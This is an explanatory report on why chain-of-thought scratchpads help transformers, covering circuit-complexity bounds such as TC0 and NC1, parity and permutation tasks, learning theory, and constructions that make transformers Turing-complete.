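# Chain-of-thought scratchpads: what intermediate steps let transformers compute and learn

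## What is a scratchpad, and in what senses can it help?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text and produces the next small piece. Given a question, it can answer immediately, or it can first write out intermediate steps, from a few words to many thousands, and then answer with those steps as part of its input. These steps are called a *scratchpad* or *chain of thought*. Models that write them tend to do much better on arithmetic, logic and programming, and researchers have developed theories to explain why.

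This report uses "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" as synonyms because both describe the same mathematical process, in which the model appends tokens to its input and reads them back. Some authors distinguish the two. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reserves "scratchpad" for a workspace where the model stores results for later reuse, and "chain of thought" for values that appear one after another.

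### One token at a time

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of L layers, each with two parts. In the *attention* part, every position gathers information from itself and the positions before it. The model scores how well each of these positions matches the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the positions' linearly transformed vectors. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run through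 the layers is a *forward pass*, and it yields one new token.

A transformer has the same number of layers however hard the question is. A longer question gives attention more pairs of positions to compare, so the total work in a forward pass grows roughly as the square of the length. But each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so a stack of L layers can perform only about L operations that each depend on the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains the benefit of a scratchpad in terms of this limit, which rises to about T when the model writes T tokens.

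To write more than one token, the model works *autoregressively*: it appends the new token to its input and runs again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, make this precise. Let f be the function that maps a string of tokens to the single next token, and let a dot stand for joining strings together. Then

f^0(x) = x

f^(i+1)(x) = f^i(x) · f(f^i(x))

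So f^T(x) is the input followed by T intermediate tokens, and the answer is the next token, f(f^T(x)). With T = 0, the model answers immediately. This definition simplifies practice in two ways. Deployed models often sample the next token from their predicted probabilities, while f always returns the same token for the same string. Theorists also usually fix T in advance as a function of the input length n, while a deployed model continues until it produces a stop token.

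The function f and its weights stay the same at every step, and only the input grows. Within a forward pass, information moves only up through the layers. Writing a token feeds a result from the top layer back into the bottom, so all L layers can process it again. Merrill and Sabharwal compare each intermediate token to a recurrent state, the memory that older sequential networks carried from one input to the next. Each token carries little information, less than 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000.

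### Parity and swaps

Two toy tasks recur in the theory. The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The string 1,0,1,1,0,0,1,0 has four ones, so its parity is 0. A scratchpad can list the running parities, 1,1,0,1,1,1,0,0, and the last entry is the answer. Each entry depends on just two bits, the previous entry and the next bit of the input. In a harder variant, *k-parity*, only k of the n bits count, and the learner has to discover which ones.

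The other task is to track objects through a series of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 2 of ABCDE gives BACDE, then swapping 2 and 3 gives BCADE, and then swapping 1 and 5 gives ECADB. Those three results are the scratchpad.

Both tasks update a small state once per input item, but they differ in how much the order matters. Parity does not depend on the order of the bits, so one can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is even, without keeping a running tally. But applying the same three swaps in reverse order turns ABCDE into CEBDA instead of ECADB. Li and colleagues use rearrangements of five objects as a standard example of an inherently serial problem, though the claim that it is serial depends on a conjecture in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

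### Where the practice came from

The word "scratchpad" comes from Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*. They wanted to address a limit of transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and so cannot spend more computation on a harder problem when they must answer in one forward pass. Without changing the architecture, they trained a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. To add 29 + 57, for example, the model writes out the schoolbook method (9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0) before the answer, 86. They expected the scratchpad to provide two benefits besides extra computation. The model can look up stored results instead of holding everything in its activations, and rounding each result to a definite token should stop small numerical errors from accumulating.

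They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad solved the task, and their accuracy on sums with nine and ten digits, which were not in the training data, improved with size. Models trained only on the answers failed even at the largest size, and failed completely on the longer sums. A scratchpad also raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy on evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. Writing out each executed line and the state of the variables raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5% on predicting what short synthetic Python programs return.

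The scratchpad did worse than direct prediction in one case, when there were only 374 real programming tasks to train on. The model that answered directly scored 10% and the one with a scratchpad scored 5%, presumably because the scratchpad model also had to learn the format of the trace. Adding traces of model-generated programs to the training data improved the scratchpad model considerably and made direct prediction worse.

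Cobbe and colleagues had already fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when they removed the steps, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026). The new idea in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was to skip the training and put eight worked examples in the prompt. With these examples, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, while models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical chains. The gain disappeared when the researchers moved the reasoning after the answer, as expected, since a model can use only the tokens before the answer to generate it. In one of their tests, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after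 some people have flipped it and others have not, which is a parity problem stated in words. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples.

Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length by default. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful outputs) to use its chain of thought. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, and its accuracy rose with the time it spent thinking. To train the R1-Zero model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and a required layout but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and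 its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As of late 2026, the scratchpad is no longer always optional. According to Anthropic's documentation, users of Claude Fable 5.2 cannot turn thinking off. They choose an effort level, and the model determines when and how much to think.

### Measuring growth

Benchmark scores like these leave the reason for the gain open. The theorems try to isolate it, and nearly all of them concern growth: how much of some resource a task demands as the input length n increases. A quantity is O(g(n)), read "order g(n)", if it never exceeds some constant multiple of g(n), and Ω(g(n)) if it never falls below one. *Constant* means that it does not grow with n at all. *Polynomial* means that it is O(n^c) for some fixed power c. The differences are enormous:

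| n | log₂ n | n² | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 64 | 256 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 1 million | about 10^301 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 | 1 trillion | about 10^301,030 |

Big-O notation omits constant factors, so a theorem that O(n) steps suffice is compatible with both n steps and 500n steps. When users pay per token, 500n steps cost far more than n.

We compare one forward pass with a *Boolean circuit*, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. The circuit's *size* is the number of gates, which measures total work. Its *depth* is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output. Depth measures how long the work takes when gates run in parallel wherever possible. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n.

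Parity shows that a circuit's depth can be much smaller than its size. A gate that outputs the parity of two bits can be built from a handful of AND, OR and NOT gates. Computing the running parities of the eight-bit string takes seven such gates in a row, so the depth is seven. Combining the bits in pairs instead gives 1,0,0,1, combining those in pairs gives 1,1, and combining those gives 0. This also takes seven gates, but the depth is only three. For n bits, the chain has depth n − 1 and the tree has depth about log₂ n. The swaps can also be combined in a tree, because two neighbouring rearrangements merge into a single one.

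So neither task needs n sequential steps. But even log n exceeds any fixed number of layers once n is large enough, so we also need to know what constant depth can compute, which depends on the gates. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) treat attention layers as parallel stages of a constant-depth circuit. Its gates may take any number of inputs because a single attention step can average over the entire string. Which such circuits exist for parity and for the swaps is a question about circuit classes.

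### Three meanings of "help"

The claim that scratchpads help can mean at least three things, and discussions often slide from one to another.

The claim that a scratchpad helps can be about *expressivity*, meaning that some setting of the weights computes the function with T intermediate steps and no setting computes it without them. This doesn't imply that training would find that setting.

A scratchpad can help *statistically*, meaning that a learner who sees the intermediate steps needs fewer examples to identify the right function. The standard measure is sample complexity. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of examples with which some learner has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every target function in the class and every distribution of inputs. This definition puts no limit on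 the learner's running time.

It can also be a claim about *optimisation*, meaning that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, reaches good weights in a feasible number of updates. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) opens with much the same division when it lists reasons a model may fail to train. The model may be overfitting, good weights may exist but gradient descent cannot find them, or no good weights may exist.

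Parity shows how the three differ. The parity of all n bits, the first case, poses no statistical problem, since it is one known function and an ideal learner needs no examples. Yet Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer computes it at every length. Flipping any of the n bits changes the parity, but the output of a one-layer transformer can be sensitive, on average over inputs, to only about √n of them (up to logarithmic factors). Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, had already built a two-layer transformer that recognises parity perfectly, but its position vectors depend on the total length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove that and other unrealistic assumptions, but use two more layers. A model with dozens of layers can therefore express parity in one pass.

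Whether intermediate steps help a model learn is a separate question, which k-parity illustrates. Suppose the answer is the parity of 3 secret bits out of 30. There are 4,060 possible sets, and on a random input each wrong set gives the right answer exactly half the time, so every example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 22 examples, the chance that any wrong set survives is below one in a thousand. If the examples also show the running parity of the secret bits, 17 are enough. The steps therefore only modestly reduce the number of examples an ideal learner needs. Learning can also be fast without them. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, solves k-parity with O(n) examples and O(n³) operations.

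Gradient descent does much worse here. Kim and Suzuki prove that when k grows in proportion to n, methods given only a slightly inexact gradient of the error on final answers cannot find the secret bits in a polynomial number of updates. They also prove that a one-layer transformer trained on the correct intermediate parities can find them in one update. Barak and colleagues (2022) call the problem "statistically easy but computationally hard" in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

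*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also trains transformers on parities over 30 bits, and reports that "sample complexity" grows exponentially with k without the intermediate steps and only linearly with them. Here "sample complexity" means the number of examples a transformer consumes before it first reaches perfect validation accuracy. The paper's theorem concerns gradient descent with limited memory. The results therefore describe what one kind of learner can extract from data, which is probably what a practitioner cares about, and they do not contradict the figures of 22 and 17. The paper's one-layer transformer for k-parity does not contradict the impossibility proof either, because its width grows with n.

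Wen and colleagues also argue that expressivity is not the main bottleneck for large language models. Without a chain of thought, these models make mistakes on tasks as simple as counting the r's in "strawberry", even though networks of that size can probably represent the solution. This is a plausibility argument, and the example is imperfect because the model receives tokens rather than individual letters. The argument looks right for parity, but it would be wrong for the swaps if the conjecture about rearrangements of five objects holds. In that case, no weights in a fixed stack of layers, at realistic numerical precision, could give the final arrangement in one pass for every n. More data or a better optimiser would not help, even though the rule is simple and training examples are easy to generate.

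## What can a transformer compute without writing anything down?

The claim that no fixed stack of layers can track swaps at every length rests on two theorems and a conjecture. The theorems are that a constant-depth circuit can reproduce a forward pass, and that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in the complexity class NC1. The conjecture is that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot solve every problem in NC1.

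### The ladder of classes

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. Five of their classes form a ladder, in which each class contains the one above it in this table:

| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Does a string contain two 1s in a row? |
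| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates added | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC1 | Circuits of depth O(log n) and polynomial size, with gates that take at most two inputs | Is a logical formula such as (1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0) true? |
| L | A program with O(log n) bits of working memory | Does a path join two points in a network of two-way links? |
| P | A program that runs for polynomial time | What does a given circuit output on given inputs? |

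A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Adding constant 0s or 1s to the inputs changes this threshold, so one gate can test whether at least k of n bits are 1. A string has exactly k ones if it passes the test for k and fails the test for k + 1. To compute parity, the circuit runs these tests for all k in parallel and checks whether the count is odd, so its depth doesn't grow with n.

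The other inclusions also have short proofs. Two-input gates can count n bits in depth O(log n), so NC1 contains TC0. A program can evaluate a circuit of that depth by traversing it and storing only the current path, which takes O(log n) bits. A program with that little memory has only polynomially many states, so it either stops within polynomial time or loops forever.

TC0 is known to be strictly more powerful than AC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, and these circuits cannot compute majority either. Nobody has proved that any later class in the chain is larger than the one before it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is even open whether TC0 equals P.

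### A forward pass as a circuit

To turn a forward pass into a circuit, we need to know how many bits the model uses for each number. Suppose it uses log₂ n bits for an input of n tokens, or about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens. Two such numbers have 20 bits between them, so there are about a million possible pairs, or n². A circuit can multiply them by using one AND gate to recognise each possible pair and one OR gate for each output bit, connected to the AND gates for the pairs that make that bit 1. Division and the exponential function in attention work the same way. If the model uses c log₂ n bits instead, for some constant c, the number of pairs rises to n²ᶜ, which is still polynomial in n.

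Adding up n numbers is harder, because they have too many possible combinations of values to list. But their total has only polynomially many possible values, and majority gates can test for all of them at once. The circuit feeds each bit worth 1 into the gates once, each bit worth 2 twice, each bit worth 4 four times, and so on. The number of 1s reaching each gate then equals the total, which the circuit finds with the same threshold tests used for parity.

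A layer consists of a fixed number of such stages. The circuit processes every position at the same time: it computes the matching scores, exponentiates them, divides each result by their sum to get the attention weights, and takes the weighted average. The feed-forward network adds a few more products and sums. If one layer takes depth 20, a 32-layer model takes depth 640, however long the input is. So the forward pass is in TC0.

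Merrill and Sabharwal proved this bound in 2023 for ordinary softmax attention with O(log n) bits of precision. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, compares this result with many others. The bound holds even if the model's vectors grow polynomially with n. In that case it is also tight, because Li and colleagues show that constant-depth transformers with polynomially long vectors and O(log n) bits of precision can solve every problem in TC0, if the weights may differ for each input length.

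### Why rounding matters

Real models store numbers in a fixed format, usually 16 or 32 bits, regardless of input length. Li and colleagues prove that a forward pass with constant precision and rounding after each operation is limited to AC0, so it cannot compute parity on long enough strings. Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer for parity therefore needs precision that grows with the input length.

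One reason is that attention can no longer average over a long input. With 10 bits after the binary point, a weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n exceeds 2,048. Rounding can also make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a tiny floating-point format that can represent 8 and 10 but rounds 9 down to 8. In that format, (1 + 4) + 5 is 10, while 1 + (4 + 5) is 8. A count that goes up by one at a time gets stuck at 8, because 8 + 1 rounds back to 8.

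In their proof, Li and colleagues treat the running total as the state of a machine with finitely many states. Rounding can make two totals equal, but it never reverses their order, so if a is at least b, then a + y is still at least b + y after rounding. This means that if adding some sequence of numbers takes the total from a up to b, adding the same sequence again cannot bring it back down to a. Computing parity requires that kind of return, from even to odd and back to even. By a classical theorem, AC0 circuits can simulate any machine that cannot cycle in this way.

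At log precision, it also matters when the model rounds. Earlier proofs of the TC0 bound assumed that the model computes each sum exactly and rounds once at the end. Li and colleagues prove the same bound with rounding after every addition, but only for fixed-point numbers. They leave open whether it holds for floating-point numbers, which models use.

I think the TC0 bound is more informative than the AC0 bound for practical input lengths, even though the AC0 bound's assumptions are closer to real hardware. A counter that increases by one gets stuck at 2,048 in the standard 16-bit floating-point format, but in the 32-bit format it can reach about 16.8 million, which exceeds the length of most inputs.

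### What falls outside TC0, if the conjecture holds

In 1986 Barrington proved that the *word problem* of S5, computing the product of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, is among the hardest problems in NC1. His proof represents logical values as rearrangements. Leaving everything in place stands for 0, and moving all five objects around a single loop stands for 1. To compute X AND Y, the proof applies X, then Y, then undoes X, then undoes Y. If either one leaves everything in place, the other is cancelled when it is undone, and the result is 0. If both are suitably chosen loops, they do not cancel, because order matters, and the result is another loop, which stands for 1. NOT takes one extra fixed rearrangement.

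Each level of a circuit makes the sequence about four times longer, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a sequence of about n² rearrangements, which is still polynomial. A TC0 circuit for the word problem would therefore give TC0 circuits for everything in NC1. The construction needs five objects because with four or fewer, nesting it deeply enough always leaves every object in place. The word problem is just as hard when only swaps are allowed, since at most four swaps produce any rearrangement of five objects.

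In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point to other problems that fall outside TC0 if the conjecture is true. Evaluating logical formulas is also among the hardest problems in NC1. Evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard, because they can encode logical formulas. With 0 and 1 as truth values, a × b is AND and 1 − a is NOT. Finding out whether a path joins two points in a network is among the hardest problems in L, which contains NC1, so it would fall outside TC0 too.

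Experiments are consistent with this. When Li and colleagues trained shallow transformers to compose rearrangements of five objects in one pass, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five, even when the training data labelled every position with the running result. Weights that solve the task could still exist, though, and training may have failed to find them.

No one had proved that TC0 and NC1 differ as of early December 2026, even though AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory that autumn. The most closely related result is VP ≠ VNP, proved in November. It shows that circuits that build polynomials by addition and multiplication must be very large to compute one particular polynomial, the permanent (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026), but it does not compare constant with logarithmic depth. OpenAI's October release includes a proof that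 random choices add no power to L (Computational Complexity, *Open No More*, 2026), but this does not separate L from neighbouring classes.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, while *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) advises against expecting one from AI soon. Even such a proof would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

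### An impossibility proof without the conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoid relying on the conjecture by choosing a different task and a narrower model. The task is to apply L functions in a row, each given in the prompt as a lookup table. For example, answering "In which country was Ana's mother born?" from a list of mothers and a list of birthplaces takes two steps. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had already proved a limit on composing functions, but only for a single attention layer.

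In the harder version that Chen and colleagues use, each lookup after the first also depends on a number in a query at the end of the prompt:

i₁ = f₁(i₀), i₂ = f₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

The prompt lists the tables in reverse, with f_L first and the query w last. Let H be the number of attention heads per layer, d the dimension of each head and p the precision in bits. The theorem is that an L-layer transformer in which each position sees only earlier ones cannot solve the task whenever

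H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

The task is hard because the functions come in reverse order. The positions that hold f₂ come before f₁ and the query, so nothing computed there can depend on which entry of f₂ will matter. Later positions have to fetch that entry, but each layer gives them only a limited number of bits per token, proportional to H · d · p. The proof goes layer by layer. After each layer, there is a large set of possible tables for the remaining functions that would all have sent the same bits forward. After L layers, the final position still cannot distinguish versions of f_L that require different answers.

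This theorem shows, without relying on the conjecture, that some tasks are much harder in a single pass than with intermediate steps. A one-layer model that writes L steps can solve the task with few parameters. But so can a model with L + 1 layers and no written steps, so the theorem does not replace the conjecture about S5. The theorem gives a different task for each depth, and each of those tasks is in TC0. The conjecture would give a single task that no fixed-depth model can solve, even if the model is much wider.

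The bound also takes effect only on prompts far longer than any used in practice. For one layer, the exponent is 1/16, so a model with H · d · p = 1,000 is sure to fail only when the prompt reaches 10^48 tokens. For a 28-layer model, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* puts the length at about 10^(10^34). The theorem proves that a limit exists, but it cannot explain a mistake on a prompt of a few thousand tokens.

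The proof also doesn't cover encoders, transformers in which every position can see the whole input. They can solve the same task in O(log L) layers. Chen and colleagues show that a comparable bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits. The best known lower bounds for these circuits are only slightly more than n connections, while simulating a single attention layer with one takes about n².

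### Depth that grows with the input

All these limits assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. If the number of layers can grow logarithmically with the input, a transformer can track the swaps by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. This takes about log₂ n rounds, which is three for eight rearrangements and 20 for a million.

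Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can do this kind of merging for all *regular languages*, the problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once from left to right. These include parity and the word problem of S5. For an input of n items, one set of weights works at every length if the model repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times. If the layers may all differ, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. So with the right weights, a 32-layer transformer can handle every input of up to 64 items, and an 80-layer transformer can handle every input of up to 262,144. A transformer can therefore solve a problem at practical lengths even when a theorem shows that it can't do so at unlimited lengths.

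They also trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, restricted to the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. For each depth, they recorded the longest length at which the best model was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about five more layers, close to the four in the formula. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven items to that length. The width result comes from just four widths, but it agrees with the theory that widening a model of fixed depth by any polynomial amount leaves it in TC0.

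The same doubling idea works for networks. A path of up to eight links from A to B exists if some midpoint C has a path of up to four links on each side. Merrill and Sabharwal use this to decide connectivity among n points in 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 points. But checking every midpoint for every pair takes room, which the construction provides by adding n³ blank tokens to the input, or about 2.1 million for 128 points.

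Merging works for the swaps because two rearrangements of five objects combine into one that is no larger. The steps of an ordinary program usually don't combine this compactly, because a summary of two steps may have to cover every possible content of the memory. Most experts believe that no such shortcut exists for the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit. If they are right, a transformer can't solve these problems even if its number of layers grows as a power of log n.

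## How do intermediate steps let it compute more?

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent operations it can do in one pass. Writing intermediate tokens lifts this limit, because each token returns a result from the top layer to the bottom. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. A model with L layers that writes T intermediate tokens makes T + 1 passes, so it can do a chain of about L × (T + 1) dependent operations instead of L, or about 32,000 for 32 layers and 1,000 tokens. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this length the model's "effective depth".

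Extra depth helps only if the model can find the right earlier results, on each pass, among everything it has read and written. To show that this is possible, theorists have chosen weights by hand that make a transformer imitate a circuit, a computer or a person doing algebra on paper.

### One token per gate

Li and colleagues prove that if circuits with T(n) gates solve a problem, where T is any polynomial, then a constant-depth transformer can solve it by writing O(T(n)) tokens, even at constant precision. The model writes the gates' values one at a time, each after the values of its inputs. The position vectors contain the circuit's wiring. Each one holds its own position number, the type of the next gate, and the positions of that gate's inputs. Attention fetches the values at those positions, and the feed-forward network applies the gate.

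Take a circuit that computes NOT x₁ and then x₂ AND (NOT x₁), with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The input fills positions 1 and 2, and the model continues from there:

| Last position | Token there | Instruction in the position vector | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (the value of x₂) | NOT of position 1 | NOT 0 = 1 |
| 3 | 1 | AND of positions 2 and 3 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |

The token at position 4 is the answer, 1. The AND gate depends on the NOT gate, but by the time the model computes the AND, the value of NOT x₁ is already a token it can look up. A circuit with a million gates in a row would take a million passes but no extra layers. Only the vectors have to get longer, to O(log n) entries, because numbering polynomially many gates takes that many bits.

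A circuit of linear size can track any machine with a fixed number of states, so O(n) written tokens are enough for parity, the swaps and every other regular language. At constant precision, a single forward pass stays within AC0 and cannot compute parity at every length, so this proves that writing steps adds power without relying on a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe transformers with a chain of thought as strictly more powerful than those without. At log precision, that claim still depends on the conjecture that polynomial-size circuits can compute some things that TC0 cannot.

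In this construction, the position vectors are effectively the program, and the layers only execute it. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that the number of parameters therefore grows slightly faster than the running time of the computation. The construction also relies on rounding to make attention weights exactly 0 or 1, so a model built for one precision can fail at a higher one.

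### One token per machine step

Merrill and Sabharwal avoid the table of wiring by imitating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite set of states, a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. A fixed table of rules determines which symbol it writes there, which way the head moves and which state comes next.

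The transformer writes one token per machine step, which records the new state, the symbol written and the move. It never writes out the tape or the position of the head, so it has to reconstruct both from this list of changes. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the model has written five tokens:

| Token | Symbol written | Move | Cell (not part of the token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | right | 0 |
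| 2 | B | right | 1 |
| 3 | C | left | 2 |
| 4 | D | right | 1 |
| 5 | E | left | 2 |

To write the sixth token, the model adds up the moves: 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is over cell 1. Tokens 2 and 4 both wrote to that cell. Token 4 came later and wrote D, so the machine reads D. Token 5 supplies the current state, and the feed-forward network applies the rule for that state and symbol. A cell is blank if no token has written to it. The question is on a separate input tape, and the model looks up its symbols in the prompt in a similar way.

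The difficulty is that attention computes averages, not sums. If the head is over cell 3, averaging the moves over five tokens gives 3/5, while averaging over eight tokens gives 3/8. Attention has to recognise that these two numbers refer to the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the *layer-norm hash*. The model first computes 1/5 or 1/8 as well, by averaging a 1 at the start token with 0s everywhere else. It then applies layer normalisation, a standard transformer operation that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the vector to a fixed length. Leaving the mean aside for a moment, dividing each pair by its length gives

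(3/5, 1/5) ÷ (√10/5) = (3/√10, 1/√10)

(3/8, 1/8) ÷ (√10/8) = (3/√10, 1/√10)

After rescaling, both pairs are about (0.949, 0.316), because they lie on the same line through the origin and differ only in length. The actual construction uses four entries, such as (3/5, 1/5, −3/5, −1/5). Their mean is already zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

Every cell gets its own direction in this way. For cells q and k, the matching score is

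(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise. Several earlier tokens may have written to the right cell, and they all score 1, so the model adds a small bonus for later tokens to select the most recent one. The score for neighbouring cells i and i − 1 is below 1 by at least 1/(2i⁴), and the bonus is smaller than that gap, so it can't make a wrong cell score highest. Finally, the model checks whether the selected cell is the target cell. If not, the head has never visited the target cell, and the model treats it as blank.

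This proof assumes averaging hard attention, in which a head reads only the positions with the highest score. It also assumes that each position can attend only to earlier positions and not to itself, that layer normalisation can apply to a selected part of a vector, and that precision grows as the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The construction works with or without position vectors.

### One program for every length, or one for each

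Merrill and Sabharwal's result is what complexity theorists call *uniform*, meaning that the transformer has the same weights for every input length, just as a computer program does not change when its input gets longer. With polynomially many written tokens, these transformers can solve every problem in P. They cannot solve any others, because an ordinary program can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

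Li and colleagues' result is *non-uniform*, because it allows a different transformer for each input length, with different circuit wiring encoded in its position vectors. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers can solve exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits can, a class called P/poly. P/poly contains P, since a circuit with O(t log t) gates can simulate t steps of a Turing machine.

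It also contains problems that no program can solve. One is to decide, given an input of n ones, whether the nth program in a fixed list ever stops. Turing proved that no program can answer this for every n. But for each n the answer is a single bit, so a tiny circuit for that n can store it, even though no procedure can find all of these circuits. The uniform result is closer to a deployed model, which has one set of weights for questions of every length, but it assumes a less realistic form of attention.

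### Working written out in ordinary notation

The tokens in both constructions look nothing like human reasoning. Feng and colleagues instead ask whether a small transformer can write the steps that a student would. One of their tasks is to evaluate arithmetic expressions. To avoid dealing with fractions and very large numbers, they work modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. In their experiments the prime is 11, and one example reads

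1 + 5 × (1 − 2) = 1 + 5 × 10 = 1 + 6 = 7

Each step carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and vectors of constant length can write such chains for expressions of any given length. Its weights may depend on that length, but their values grow only polynomially with it. Attention heads find and copy the parts that stay the same, and the feed-forward networks do the calculations, partly with lookup tables. Because each step repeats what remains of the expression, the chain's length grows roughly as the square of the input length. A chain that recorded only the changes would be shorter, but here each step contains everything the model needs to write the next one.

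For systems of linear equations, four layers are enough. The model follows Gaussian elimination and rewrites all the equations each time it removes a variable. For example, it starts from

2x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ = 8, x₁ + 7x₂ = 0, 2x₂ + x₃ = 1

and ends with x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 10, which is correct modulo 11.

These chains use the transformer's ability to reread its input. Feng and colleagues prove that a recurrent network, which reads a sequence once and keeps only a summary in memory, cannot write the same arithmetic chains at constant size. It would have to reproduce nearly the whole expression from memory, so its memory must grow almost in proportion to the input.

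They extend the result to *dynamic programming*, a method that solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. A typical example is edit distance, the minimum cost of turning one string into another. Suppose inserting or deleting a letter costs 2 and replacing one costs 3. The last operation in turning CAT into CUB can be one of the following:

- Turn CAT into CU for 5, then insert B for 2, which makes 7.
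- Turn CA into CUB for 5, then delete T for 2, which makes 7.
- Turn CA into CU for 3, then replace T with B for 3, which makes 6.

So the answer is 6, which the model can compute from three earlier entries and two letters. If each entry depends on a fixed number of earlier entries and input symbols, and small networks can compute the rules, then a transformer of constant size can write out a table of any given size. The model in the proof writes each entry as a vector of numbers, which it rounds to the nearest permitted value, whereas an ordinary language model writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

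### Turing completeness, from hard attention to softmax

A class of models is *Turing-complete* if, for every computer program, it contains a model that can carry out the same computation, however long it takes. *Attention is Turing-Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) started this line of work with a transformer that wrote one output per Turing machine step. That transformer had a separate encoder for the input, and its vector for position i contained i itself as well as 1/i and 1/i². Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the idea to the decoder-only design of current language models. They avoided using i because it grows without limit, and layer normalisation keeps a model from representing such numbers.

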